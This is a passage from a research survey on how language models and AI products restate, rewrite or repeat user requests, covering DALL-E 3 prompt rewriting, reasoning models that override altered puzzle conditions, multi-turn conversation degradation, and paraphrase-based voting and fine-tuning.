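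Leviathan and colleagues suggested discarding the first copy from memory after prefill. When Widjaja and colleagues tried this on Qwen, average accuracy fell to 64.4%, below the score with no repetition. Their method, PartRep, keeps the original prompt and repeats only the roughly 15% of tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. A small add-on network picks these tokens partway through prefill. PartRep averaged 68.3%, almost the same as full repetition, with about 60% of its memory use and 79% of its prefill work. It also avoided the losses on MMLU. However, developers have to train a new add-on for each model, so PartRep loses some of the appeal of full repetition, which only requires pasting the prompt twice.

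None of these experiments tests whether repetition corrects a misreading. A second copy contains no new information, so it can resolve an ambiguity only if the model failed to use a clue that was already there. That could happen when the clue comes after the ambiguous words. In "Was Mother Teresa born on an even month?", the ambiguous phrase comes last, so the model can already use the rest of the sentence to interpret it, and repetition would probably do little. A restatement can replace "even month" with "a month whose number is even". The recommendation experiment by Kusano and colleagues also suggests that the two methods are not equivalent, since rewording raised the score and verbatim repetition lowered it.

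### Training the model to skip the restatement

The second substitute moves the restatement to training. It uses *distillation*, which means training a model to directly give the answers that a slower procedure produces. Yu and colleagues at Meta call the direct answer "System 1" and the slower procedure "System 2", after the psychological distinction between automatic and deliberate thinking. They used Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student.

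They started with questions that had no answer key. For each last-letter question, they ran the two-step procedure eight times and took the majority answer, dropping the question if no answer had a majority. For coin flips, they sampled eight times at each of the two steps, because a single restatement had given poor results. They then fine-tuned the model on the original questions paired with the final answers, leaving out the restatements. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tokens the model wrote per question, including any restatement.

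| Method | Last letters: accuracy | Last letters: tokens | Coin flips: accuracy | Coin flips: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 30.0% | 27.1 | 56.1% | 61.9 |
| One-step RaR | 39.5% | 106.6 | 58.5% | 158.9 |
| Two-step RaR | 44.5% | 41.5 | 77.2% | 112.4 |
| After training on plain answers | 69.5% | 24.4 | 54.5% | 30.4 |
| After training on two-step RaR answers | 98.0% | 25.5 | 75.7% | 50.3 |

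On coin flips, the trained model kept nearly all the benefit of restating while using less than half the tokens. At 50 tokens a second, each answer would take 1.0 second instead of 2.2. On last letters, the trained model did far better than the procedure it learned from.

Comparing the rows makes the last-letter result look less like a transfer of better readings. Training on the model's own plain answers, with the same voting, accounted for 39.5 points of the 68-point gain in accuracy, so much of the improvement came from practice on a narrow task. The training questions followed the same pattern as the test questions, and three training updates were enough. Voting also mattered, since accuracy reached only 87.5% when Yu and colleagues kept every RaR answer without a vote. The restating prompt was also specific to the task, because it told the model to separate the two words in the revised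 question, which is a hint about how to solve the puzzle. The coin-flip result is better evidence for restating, because training on plain answers did not help there.

The trained model may also have learned to give a short worked answer instead of solving the puzzle in one step. Joining two letters takes only a few tokens, but its "direct" answers averaged 25.5, which is enough to name each letter first.

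Distillation can fail on mathematics problems. When Yu and colleagues distilled chain-of-thought answers to GSM8K problems, the trained model got 7.1% right using 18 tokens per problem, compared with 52.8% and 270 tokens for the original model when it wrote out its reasoning. If a restatement helps by giving the model space to work through the problem, removing it may remove the benefit too. Distillation is more promising where the restatement only settles what the question means.

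Yu and colleagues tested distillation on *System 2 Attention*, an earlier method in which a model rewrites a request without the user's opinions and then answers the rewritten version. They used trivia questions with remarks such as "I think the answer is Roald Dahl but I'm really not sure". On questions with such remarks, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 76.0% with the rewriting step and to 81.3% after distillation. The average reply shrank from 147 tokens with rewriting to 56 after distillation.

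Distillation also made the model less sensitive to its prompt. Yu and colleagues tried the coin-flip questions as they were, with "Flip means reverse" added, and with a further instruction to answer yes or no. Across the three prompts, the original model's accuracy ranged from 52.9% to 66.8%, and the distilled model's from 74.5% to 78.9%. The prompts are not true paraphrases, because the first addition explains a word, but the smaller range suggests that the distilled model depended less on the explanation.

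The vote that selects the training answers can also pick an answer based on a misreading. This is more likely with yes-or-no questions than with last-letter puzzles, because all wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same and their votes can't split. Suppose a model misreads a yes-or-no question in 60% of its restatements, and each misreading reverses the answer. In a vote of eight, the wrong answer wins about 59% of the time, the right one wins 17%, and the rest are ties. If ties are dropped, 77% of the remaining questions of this kind would have a wrong target, and fine-tuning on those targets would train the model to repeat the misreading.

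Both substitutes save time by leaving out text a person could check. A person can spot GPT-4's misreading of "even month" in a restatement but not in a bare "No". With repetition, the model never writes a restatement, and with distillation, the developer discards it before training. The developer could read a sample first, which would catch common misreadings in the training questions but not those that appear after release.

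## Products that rewrite or restate the user's request

Users can correct a misreading in a restatement only if the product shows them the restatement, and some products don't. When OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 3 through ChatGPT in October 2023, GPT-4 turned each request into a more detailed prompt, and DALL-E 3 received only that prompt. Unlike the answering model in Deng and colleagues' two-step method, DALL-E 3 could not check the rewrite against the original request.

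### Why OpenAI rewrites image prompts

Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues point out that web captions often leave out backgrounds, colors and the positions of objects, and some are advertisements or jokes. They trained a separate model to write long, accurate descriptions, then trained DALL-E 3 on a mix of 95% generated descriptions and 5% original captions. This made the model better at following detailed prompts, but short prompts now differed from most of its training captions, and image models do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They therefore had GPT-4 expand short requests, which they call "upsampling".

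Expansion can clear up a confusing request. GPT-4 turned "Paying for a quarter-sized pizza with a pizza-sized quarter" into a scene in which a customer holds a gigantic coin and a cashier hands over a tiny pizza. Describing each object with its own size makes the image model less likely to swap the sizes. GPT-4 also repaired a badly misspelled prompt about a small boat, but added a serene lake, warm sunlight and birds.

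Long prompts helped DALL-E 3 more than the older DALL-E 2 on DrawBench, a set of test prompts for image generators. With long prompts instead of short ones, the share of pictures that GPT-4 with vision judged correct rose from 70.4% to 81.0% for DALL-E 3, but only from 49.0% to 52.4% for DALL-E 2. This fits the explanation that DALL-E 3 had learned to rely on detail, although the two models differ in many other ways.

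Products also rewrite requests to enforce policy rather than to recover what the user meant. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removes the names of public figures, describes branded objects in generic terms and adds characteristics to people whom the user left undescribed. OpenAI had found in an early trial that DALL-E 3's pictures of people were mostly of young white women, so it tuned the rewriting to make them more varied. The company acknowledged that rewrites "may alter the meaning of the prompt", and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human features to nonhuman things. A second round of rewriting by GPT-4 raised the score for following OpenAI's own prompt guidelines from 64.0 to 75.3, but OpenAI launched without it, partly because of the delay it added.

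In *What's new with DALL·E 3?* (2023), OpenAI explained that GPT-4 also rewrote every prompt from developers who used DALL-E 3 in their own programs, and that developers could not turn this off. One example expands the seven-word prompt "An infinite, uniform grid of tessellated cubes" to 54 words. The rewrite specifies an isometric view and consistent lighting, and describes the picture as both carefully "painted" and digitally rendered.

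OpenAI suggested that developers who wanted more control include instructions for the rewriter in the prompt. Users also came up with their own instructions. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Do you want DALLE3 to stick to your prompt*, recommends starting a long prompt with "My prompt has full detail so no need to add more". For a short prompt, it recommends telling ChatGPT that the user needs to test how the tool handles very simple prompts. So users who wanted a request left unchanged had to give the rewriter a reason, whether or not it was true.

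Willison (2023), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that ChatGPT turned one request into several prompts, each for a different picture, and that users could read these prompts by clicking on the images. But users had to think to click, and they could do so only after the pictures had been made.

### What image systems do now

DALL-E 3 is being phased out, but OpenAI still rewrites image prompts automatically. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, now lists existing DALL-E 3 deployments as no longer working and directs customers to the newer GPT Image models. OpenAI states in the current documentation for its image generation tool that the main language model will "automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". The developer's program receives the revised prompt in a field called "revised_prompt", along with the image.

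The example request in the documentation, for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf", does not specify which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt gives it to the otter, which is the more likely reading, but a user who had pictured the cat in the scarf would get the wrong image. The revised prompt also makes both animals "cute and friendly" and asks for a heartwarming style, neither of which was in the request. The developer decides whether to show the revised prompt to the user.

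OpenAI recommends a different interface for generating a single image from one prompt, in which the developer selects the image model directly without specifying a language model. The interface that goes through a language model is meant for conversations in which the user keeps editing the picture.

### An experiment in which rewriting hurt

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) report a randomized experiment on how hidden rewriting affects people who know exactly what they want. In December 2023, they recruited 2,059 people online and showed each person one of 15 pictures, such as an architectural photograph or a piece of graphic design. Participants had 25 minutes to reproduce the picture as closely as possible by writing prompts, and had to make at least ten attempts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was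 in the top 20%. The analysis covers 18,560 prompts from the 1,893 people who completed the task properly.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to DALL-E 2 or to one of two versions of DALL-E 3. In the "revised" version, GPT-4 rewrote prompts as usual. In the "verbatim" version, a hidden instruction told GPT-4 to leave prompts unchanged, which greatly reduced rewriting but did not eliminate it. No participant knew that GPT-4 might rewrite prompts, and none saw a rewrite.

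Jahani and colleagues scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and averaging their similarity to the target. They measured similarity with CLIP, a neural network that represents each image as a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists.

| Version | Treatment of the prompt | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, verbatim | Mostly unchanged | 0.0164 |
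| DALL-E 3, revised | Rewritten by GPT-4 | 0.0069 |

Rewriting reduced the newer model's advantage from 0.0164 to 0.0069, a drop of 58% (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). Even before rewriting, the advantage was modest, at about 0.19 standard deviations. The researchers read the rewrites and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

Jahani and colleagues also ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on the verbatim version of DALL-E 3, and similarity rose by 0.0084. The remaining 0.0079 of the full gain came from people adjusting their prompts to the better model, mainly by writing more. Their prompts were 24% longer than those of DALL-E 2 users, with about the same share of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably description rather than padding. GPT-4's rewriting lowered similarity by 0.0095, slightly more than people gained by adjusting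 their prompts. Participants whose prompts were rewritten would have done about as well with DALL-E 3 if they had written prompts like those of DALL-E 2 users and GPT-4 had left them unchanged.

Both GPT-4 and the participants added detail, but only the participants could see the target picture. Suppose a rewrite adds five details and each has a 70% chance of matching what the user has in mind. The chance that all five match is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. This doesn't matter to someone who asks for "a bird scaring a scarecrow" with no particular bird in mind, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to reproduce a specific picture. Omissions from a precise prompt can also be informative. A person describing a photograph of an empty street may not mention people because there are none, but a rewriter that treats every omission as a gap to fill may add some.

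Hidden rewriting also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. A participant who changed one word and got a worse picture could not tell whether that word caused the problem or whether GPT-4 had changed something else.

The result applies most directly to people with exact requirements, who are also the people most likely to write a detailed prompt. It does not show that rewriting is bad for image requests in general, because the score rewards only closeness to a target. A rewrite that turned a vague request into a more attractive picture would not score higher for doing so. Both models are also from 2023, and a newer language model may be better at recognizing a prompt that doesn't need rewriting.

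### Research agents and coding assistants

A research agent is a system that searches the web and writes a report, often over many minutes. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, describes three steps in ChatGPT's version. First, a smaller model such as GPT-4.1 asks the user about goals, preferences and constraints. That model or a similar one then combines the request and the answers into a more detailed prompt. Finally, the research model works from that prompt.

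The questions let the user supply missing details that DALL-E 3's rewriter would have to guess. The rewriting step can still introduce a mistake, because the user answers the questions before the new prompt is written and isn't asked to approve it. A mistake is also harder to notice in a long report than in a picture. Someone can tell at a glance that the wrong animal has the scarf, but a report on a slightly different question may look fine.

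Developers who use the research models directly get neither the clarifying questions nor the rewriting. The models start work on the prompt as they receive it. OpenAI advises developers to add the two steps themselves if they need them, but considers them unnecessary when the prompt is already detailed enough. Jahani and colleagues' result supports skipping them in that case.

Assistants that carry out long tasks can restate the request to the user. OpenAI's 2025 guide to GPT-5 covered opening updates that do this, which were meant to help people follow long tasks. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that these updates could include a paraphrase of the user's goal and a structured plan. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends a shorter opening, in which the model acknowledges the request and states its first step in one or two sentences. The user sees text sooner, and OpenAI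 notes that this can make the model seem more responsive "without changing the underlying task". Users can learn less about how the model read the request from a first step such as "I'll look through the payment code" than from a paraphrase of the goal.

The guides for later models rely less on restating and more on assumptions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes that model as better at inferring a user's underlying goal from context, and asks developers to specify which ambiguities should lead to a question. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises letting the model make "reasonable, reversible assumptions" about unclear details, state them and continue. A stated assumption is a partial restatement that gives only what the model added, so it is quicker to check than a full paraphrase.

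It also matters when the model states its assumptions. An OpenAI cheat sheet for coding with GPT-5 includes a sample instruction to choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed and document it afterwards, rather than ask the user to confirm it. The user then learns of a misreading only after the model has acted on it. An assumption that appears only in an early update is easy to miss. One sample instruction for GPT-6.2 tells the model that the interface collapses these updates once the final answer appears, and that the answer should be complete by itself. A developer who wants users to check an assumption should therefore have the model repeat it in the final answer.

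### Approval before the work starts

A product can also make the model wait until the user accepts the restatement. In the forum thread *Prompting tips for coding with GPT-5*, a user shared a prompt that tells the model to rewrite a programming request in more detail, show the result and ask, "Shall I proceed with generating the code from this prompt?" The model works from the new version if the user says yes and otherwise waits for corrections. The prompt is not an OpenAI recommendation.

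| Design | Example | When the user can correct a misreading | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rewrite | DALL-E 3 in the experiment | After seeing the result | The user can't see what caused the mistake |
| Visible restatement | A paraphrase of the goal before a long task | While the model works, if the user is reading | The model may act before the user objects |
| Approved restatement | The forum prompt for coding | Before the model starts | Every request waits for the user |

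Approval is the only one of the three designs that stops the model from acting on a misreading the user has spotted. Whether it is worth the interruption depends on how much time a mistake would waste. If m is the probability that the restatement is wrong, c the probability that the user notices, and L the time a wrong run would waste, approval saves m × c × L per request on average. With m at 10% and c at 50%, it saves a minute on a 20-minute research task, longer than most people need to read a few sentences. On a four-second answer, it saves a fifth of a second. These values of m and c are illustrative, but the two cases differ so much that other plausible values would lead to the same choice.

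OpenAI's current advice follows similar logic but is based on reversibility instead of time. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.6 recommends requiring confirmation for purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and any major expansion of the task, while letting the model read files, edit relevant code and run tests without asking. OpenAI also warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can lead the model to seek approval for safe steps the user already expects. The guide to GPT-6.2 has a similar list of reasons to stop, and says the model may propose a step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. Developers can also avoid much of the waiting by giving the model a tool for asking a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer.

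Those rules catch risky actions but may miss misreadings. A model that misreads which report a user wants could finish the wrong one without doing anything destructive. It would have no reason to stop unless it recognized that the request was ambiguous.

The benefit of approval also depends on c, since asking for approval only adds a delay if the user doesn't read the restatement. The experiment by Jahani and colleagues provides no estimate of c because participants never saw the rewrites, and OpenAI's guides to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 give no figure for it. A direct test would show people restatements of their own requests, some with a deliberate error, and count how many errors they caught before approving. The test could also vary the length of the restatements, because in the 54-word version of the cube prompt, the user has to find the new decisions among phrases that only repeat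 the request. A short list of what the model added would probably be easier to check, but it would omit any misreading of the user's words that the model didn't identify as an assumption.

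## Wrong assumptions that persist in reasoning and long conversations

Reasoning models write many restatements that no user approves, since reinforcement learning often teaches them to begin by repeating the request, as Leviathan and colleagues noted. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, offer evidence on how such habits could arise. They grouped the sentences in nine reasoning models' chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of step per model. They then took the version of each model from before its reasoning training and nudged it towards the right kind of step at the right moment. For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, this closed about 76% of the gap in math accuracy between the two versions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could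 already perform. Ordinary models can already reword a problem, so training could make rewording a habit just by rewarding the answers that followed it.

Restating a request carries a risk because every later token depends on the restatement as well as on the request. Suppose a model restates a problem correctly 90% of the time, and answers correctly 95% of the time when it does. If q is its chance of answering correctly after a wrong restatement, its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × q. Accuracy is 91.5% if q is 60%, but only 85.5% under complete lock-in, where the model never recovers from a wrong restatement and q is zero.

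### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow a stated condition or replace it with a more familiar one. Its 164 problems look like well-known ones, but a condition has been changed so that the answer is different. Eighty are variants of ten classic puzzles, and the change makes most of these variants trivial. One asks which of 12 coins is heavier, after stating that all the coins are identical. Another asks how to measure 3 gallons of water with a set of jugs that includes a 3-gallon jug. The other 84 are altered competition math problems.

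The rabbit puzzle shows how a substitution happens. In the classic version, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month. The number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and reaches 144 in the twelfth month. Jang and colleagues made the rabbits "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A model without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model considered the literal meaning but rejected it as trivial, reinterpreted the rabbits as "temporarily infertile" and applied the Fibonacci sequence. Changing that one word turned the problem back into the classic one, so the answer would be wrong even if the arithmetic that followed were perfect.

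Jang and colleagues ran each puzzle 16 times per model and asked all the models to reason step by step, so the comparison is between short and long reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Long reasoning off | Long reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 (off) and R1 (on) | 54.0% | 50.6% |
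| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |

Long reasoning raised the larger Qwen model's error rate from 35.5% to 62.0% but made almost no difference to Gemini. An older Qwen model improved by eight points with reasoning training. So longer reasoning does not always cause this weakness.

The math results point the same way, but they are less trustworthy because some of the answer keys are wrong. One example asks for which x the fraction (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2, and its key gives 3 and −1. At −1 the fraction is 0/0, so only 3 is correct. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters are different whole numbers from 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. The worked solution gives 1/36, but (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6)/(7 × 8 × 9) equals 1/84, which is smaller. A model that solved either problem correctly would be marked wrong, and strong reasoners may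 lose more points this way than weak ones. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026), which reuses both problem sets, first removed items with ambiguous or ill-defined answers.

Jang and colleagues argue that the models read the condition correctly and then overrode it, rather than misreading it. They had GPT-4o-mini check whether the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought reflected the puzzle's conditions. With long reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's replies passed this check, but only 38% of those reached the right answer. With it off, 84% passed, and 74% of those were right. A reply could pass if any of its steps resembled any step of the correct solution, so the model may still have misread the puzzle in some of the replies that passed. The rabbit reply is clearer evidence, because the model mentioned the literal meaning before rejecting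 it.

To find out where the reasoning switches to the familiar solution, they compared each paragraph of it with two reference solutions, one for the original problem and one for the altered version. Their *contamination ratio* is the share of paragraphs closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem. Accuracy held up until the ratio reached about 40% and then fell sharply. In replies that ended in a wrong answer, contamination grew as the reasoning went on, so the models often started on the altered problem and drifted towards the original.

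Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in these failures. Sometimes the model generates so many interpretations that it abandons the plain one. Sometimes it assumes that the user made a mistake, as when a model treated the statement "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo. Sometimes it attends to only part of the instructions. Suspecting a typo is sometimes reasonable, because a person who garbles a famous puzzle may want the classic answer. But a model that acts on the suspicion should tell the user, who otherwise unknowingly gets the answer to a different question.

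Telling the model that the problem had no typos and that it must follow the problem as written helped somewhat. With the best of three such statements, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered problems from AIME, an American math competition, rose from 29.6% to 42.7%. Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens raised accuracy more, to 51.5%, but lowered it from 72.8% to 28.7% on the unaltered versions. A developer can't know in advance which problems have an unusual condition, so a short limit on reasoning is a poor general remedy.

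*Phantom Recall* (2025) later found similar failures on other puzzles. It tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best models were almost perfect on the classics but much worse on the altered versions, where they often gave the solution to the original puzzle. Prompts that asked for structured thinking reliably helped but didn't close the gap, which is further evidence that reasoning can either help or hurt.

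In *TuringSpace*, a November 2026 study of interactive visual puzzles, the wrong belief formed earlier. In the open models whose full reasoning the researchers could read, it appeared in the first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on it. The models often justified it with assumptions about how such puzzles usually work, which nothing on the screen supported. Even models that worked out a correct alternative tended to invent evidence for their first belief. Because these errors form early, checking the opening restatement could catch them, but it would miss cases where a model states a condition correctly and drops it later.

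The leading models of 2026 seem to have no published scores on Jang and colleagues' puzzles. The puzzles have been public since May 2025, so a high score now could partly reflect familiarity with the altered versions.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

In a conversation, a model can form a wrong assumption because the user hasn't finished explaining. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much this lowers performance. They took 600 complete requests from existing tests, covering programming, database queries, software commands, school math, table captions and summaries, and split each into pieces that together held the same information. GPT-4o-mini then played a user who revealed at most one piece per message.

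One of the math problems is about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions, one message at a time, his sister, the rate of 20 an hour, the target of 60, and the melting. If a model answers after the fourth message, its answer will be three hours. The fifth message changes the answer to five hours, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, leaving a net gain of 12. To reach five hours, the model has to discard its earlier answer instead of adjusting it.

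Laban and colleagues ran 15 models ten times on each request, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Performance was on average 39% lower when the request arrived in pieces over several messages. Putting all the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list kept 95% of the original performance, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The models kept most of their ability. Their score in the best tenth of runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their good and bad runs on the same request more than doubled. Splitting a request into two messages was enough to cause the problem. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the others.

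Two repairs restate what the user has already said. In *recap*, the user adds a final message that repeats every piece. In *snowball*, each new message repeats all the earlier pieces. Laban and colleagues tried both on four of the six tasks:

| Delivery of the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
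| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o, while snowball recovered 31% and 18%. Recap is harder to use in practice because an application can't identify the last message in advance. It also gave the models an extra attempt. According to the 2026 conference version by Laban and colleagues, a conversation gets the score of its best answer, so an extra attempt can raise the score but can't lower it.

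The comparison between recap and the single message is the best evidence for lock-in. In both cases the model eventually gets a message containing the whole request, but in recap an earlier conversation comes first. GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower with recap and GPT-4o scored 14 points lower, even though they could answer several times. Repeating the user's words helps, but it doesn't cancel the effect of what the model has already written.

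Other results suggest that the model's early answers cause much of the drop in scores. On programming and math, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when the first attempt came in the final fifth. This is only a correlation, and some requests may both invite an early answer and be harder to get right. But the answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even among fully correct programs, those from split conversations were 27% longer than those from single messages, which fits the idea that models keep parts of earlier guesses and build around them. When Laban and colleagues split up a translation task, scores didn't fall. Each new batch of sentences left the earlier translations valid, so the models didn't need to revise them.

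Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misjudge what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. The models' high scores on single messages support this view, as does an experiment in *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which used a model's behavior on complete requests to train the same model on requests split across several messages. After this training, small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance, without help from a stronger model.

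Newer models have improved only a little without such training. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team had retested models from GPT-5 onward by February 2026 and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

The drop also depends on the task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require combining several facts, with access to documents from a search system. When the question arrived in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average if the search used the whole conversation and by 16.3% if it used only the latest message. Some of the loss occurred because the search system found worse documents when the question was reworded. For some search systems, repeating the earlier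 messages almost eliminated the loss, a much better result than Laban and colleagues got without search. The drop may also have been smaller because a short factual answer is easier to replace than a half-written program.

### Keeping the original request in view

Keeping the user's own words next to the restatement is a worthwhile safeguard, because a model can't recover a condition that is missing from its input. Mekala and colleagues saw accuracy collapse on one task when the model had only a rewritten version.

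Keeping the original text in context makes it possible for a model to recover from a wrong assumption, but doesn't ensure that the model rereads the text. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, the original was in context throughout, and reasoning models still replaced "permanently" with "temporarily". In the recap condition, the original was also in context, complete and recent.

Removing the model's earlier guesses may matter more. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and to paste the result into a new conversation. The new conversation then starts with something close to the single message with all the pieces, which scored far better than recap. Users should read the summary before pasting it, because the model writes it with its wrong answers still in its context and may list one of its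 assumptions as a requirement.

The same idea could work inside an application. A second model, or the same model in a fresh conversation, could receive only the original request and the final answer and check whether the answer meets every stated condition. Without the argument for why the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, it would start from the user's words instead of several pages of reasoning about a different problem. None of these studies tested such a check, and a checker trained on the same famous puzzles might make the same substitution.

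### Voting over several rewordings

Another safeguard is to use several restatements instead of relying on one. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had a model write up to eight rewordings of a math problem, solve each several times and return the most common answer. They call this *Self-Consistency-over-Paraphrases*. Ordinary *self-consistency* picks the most common answer from repeated attempts at the original wording. Both methods used 40 answers per problem (five per rewording when there were eight), so any gain came from the variety of wordings, not from extra attempts.

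In one example, the answer depends on how the model reads the question. Jenna has four roommates, the electricity bill is $100 a month, and the model is asked how much each roommate pays per year if they split it equally. GPT-3.5 answered $300 in 80% of its attempts, which divides the bill by four and leaves Jenna out. The intended answer is $240. Voting among answers to the original wording would almost always return $300, no matter how many votes there were. When a rewording said that Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people", the share of correct answers rose from 15% to 95%.

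Rewordings can also lose information. In another problem, Howie buys one vanilla and one chocolate cupcake for each of 27 people, which makes 54. The rewording mentioned both flavors but not that each person gets one of each. Correct answers fell from 80% to 25%, and the most common answer became 27. The method gives the solver only the rewording, so the solver could not detect the omission.

Across one set of school math problems, 11.7% of rewordings raised the share of correct answers by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25, so relying on one rewording was risky. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on 300 of these problems was 76.3% for the original wording, 72.2% for a single rewording and 79.3% for a vote over eight. Gains on three other tests were between 0.5 and 2.8 points. Showing the model examples of rewordings that had helped added slightly more, but finding those examples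 requires problems with known answers.

Zhou and colleagues found that good rewordings concentrated the answers on the right one, while most bad rewordings scattered them. Voting can therefore help even when bad rewordings are as common as good ones. Suppose three of eight rewordings are good and each gives the right answer five times, for 15 votes. The other five produce 25 wrong answers. If these are spread evenly over five numbers, each gets 5 votes and the right answer wins. But if all five bad rewordings share a misreading that leads to the same number, the wrong answer wins by 25 to 15.

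Shared misreadings are likely when one model writes all the rewordings, because it can misread the original before it writes any of them. If that happens on 30% of problems and the same mistake ends up in every rewording, accuracy cannot exceed 70%, however many rewordings the model writes. For example, a model may overlook the permanently infertile rabbits in the altered Fibonacci puzzle and write eight rewordings of the standard puzzle instead. The answers to all eight would agree, and that agreement would look like strong evidence.

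Having a different model write the rewordings could make shared errors less common. When GPT-4 wrote them for GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% on the school math problems and from 50% to 54% on a harder set. Llama 2 gained eight points on the first set but lost three on the second. Each set had 100 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Some of the gain may also have come from GPT-4's better writing rather than its independence from the model answering the problems.

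Voting over rewordings seems to add less for stronger models. GPT-4, with worked examples in its prompt, gained between 0 and 4 points over ordinary self-consistency on sets of 100 problems. Forty answers per question is also a lot for a product that has to respond quickly. The method needs answers that software can match and count, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't directly apply to research reports or long programs, where a wrong assumption wastes the most work.

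## Fine-tuning on many wordings of the same task

Voting over several rewordings can require forty answers for every question. Fine-tuning on many wordings needs the rewordings only during training, and the finished model answers each request once. If the developer has the right answers to the training questions, fine-tuning also avoids a weakness of voting, because the model learns the right answer under every wording instead of the answer it gave most often.

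### Training with and without the right answers

In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA3-8B on tests of reasoning and reading, changing the instruction every few training steps. Ten language models wrote the instructions, 400 for training and 50 for testing. On the 50 new instructions, accuracy averaged 87.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points across instructions. Training on a single human-designed instruction gave 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. About ten good instructions were usually enough for most of the benefit. The test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions, so the result applies only to new wordings of tasks the model has practiced.

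*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduces swarm distillation, a training method that doesn't require the correct answers to be known. The model answers a question under one wording, and training makes that answer more probable under another. Each wording is used in both roles. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) proves that, when all wordings are weighted equally, this training pulls the model's predictions under each wording towards their average. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 90%, 60% and 30% under three wordings. Training pulls all three towards 60%, even if the correct answer is "no".

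On a model with 3 billion parameters, swarm distillation raised accuracy on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points. It failed badly on WSC, a test of what a pronoun refers to, where accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. Yet agreement between wordings on that test rose from 0.26 to 0.46 on a scale that corrects for chance. Zhou and colleagues used this scale, called *Fleiss' kappa*, to decide when to stop training:

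κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is the share of pairs of wordings that agree, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each wording picked answers at random at their overall frequencies. The correction guards against collapse, in which a model gives the same answer to every question and so agrees with itself perfectly. It doesn't guard against agreement on wrong answers. An earlier snapshot of the model did improve accuracy on WSC, but finding it required the correct answers.

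### Measuring sensitivity one question at a time

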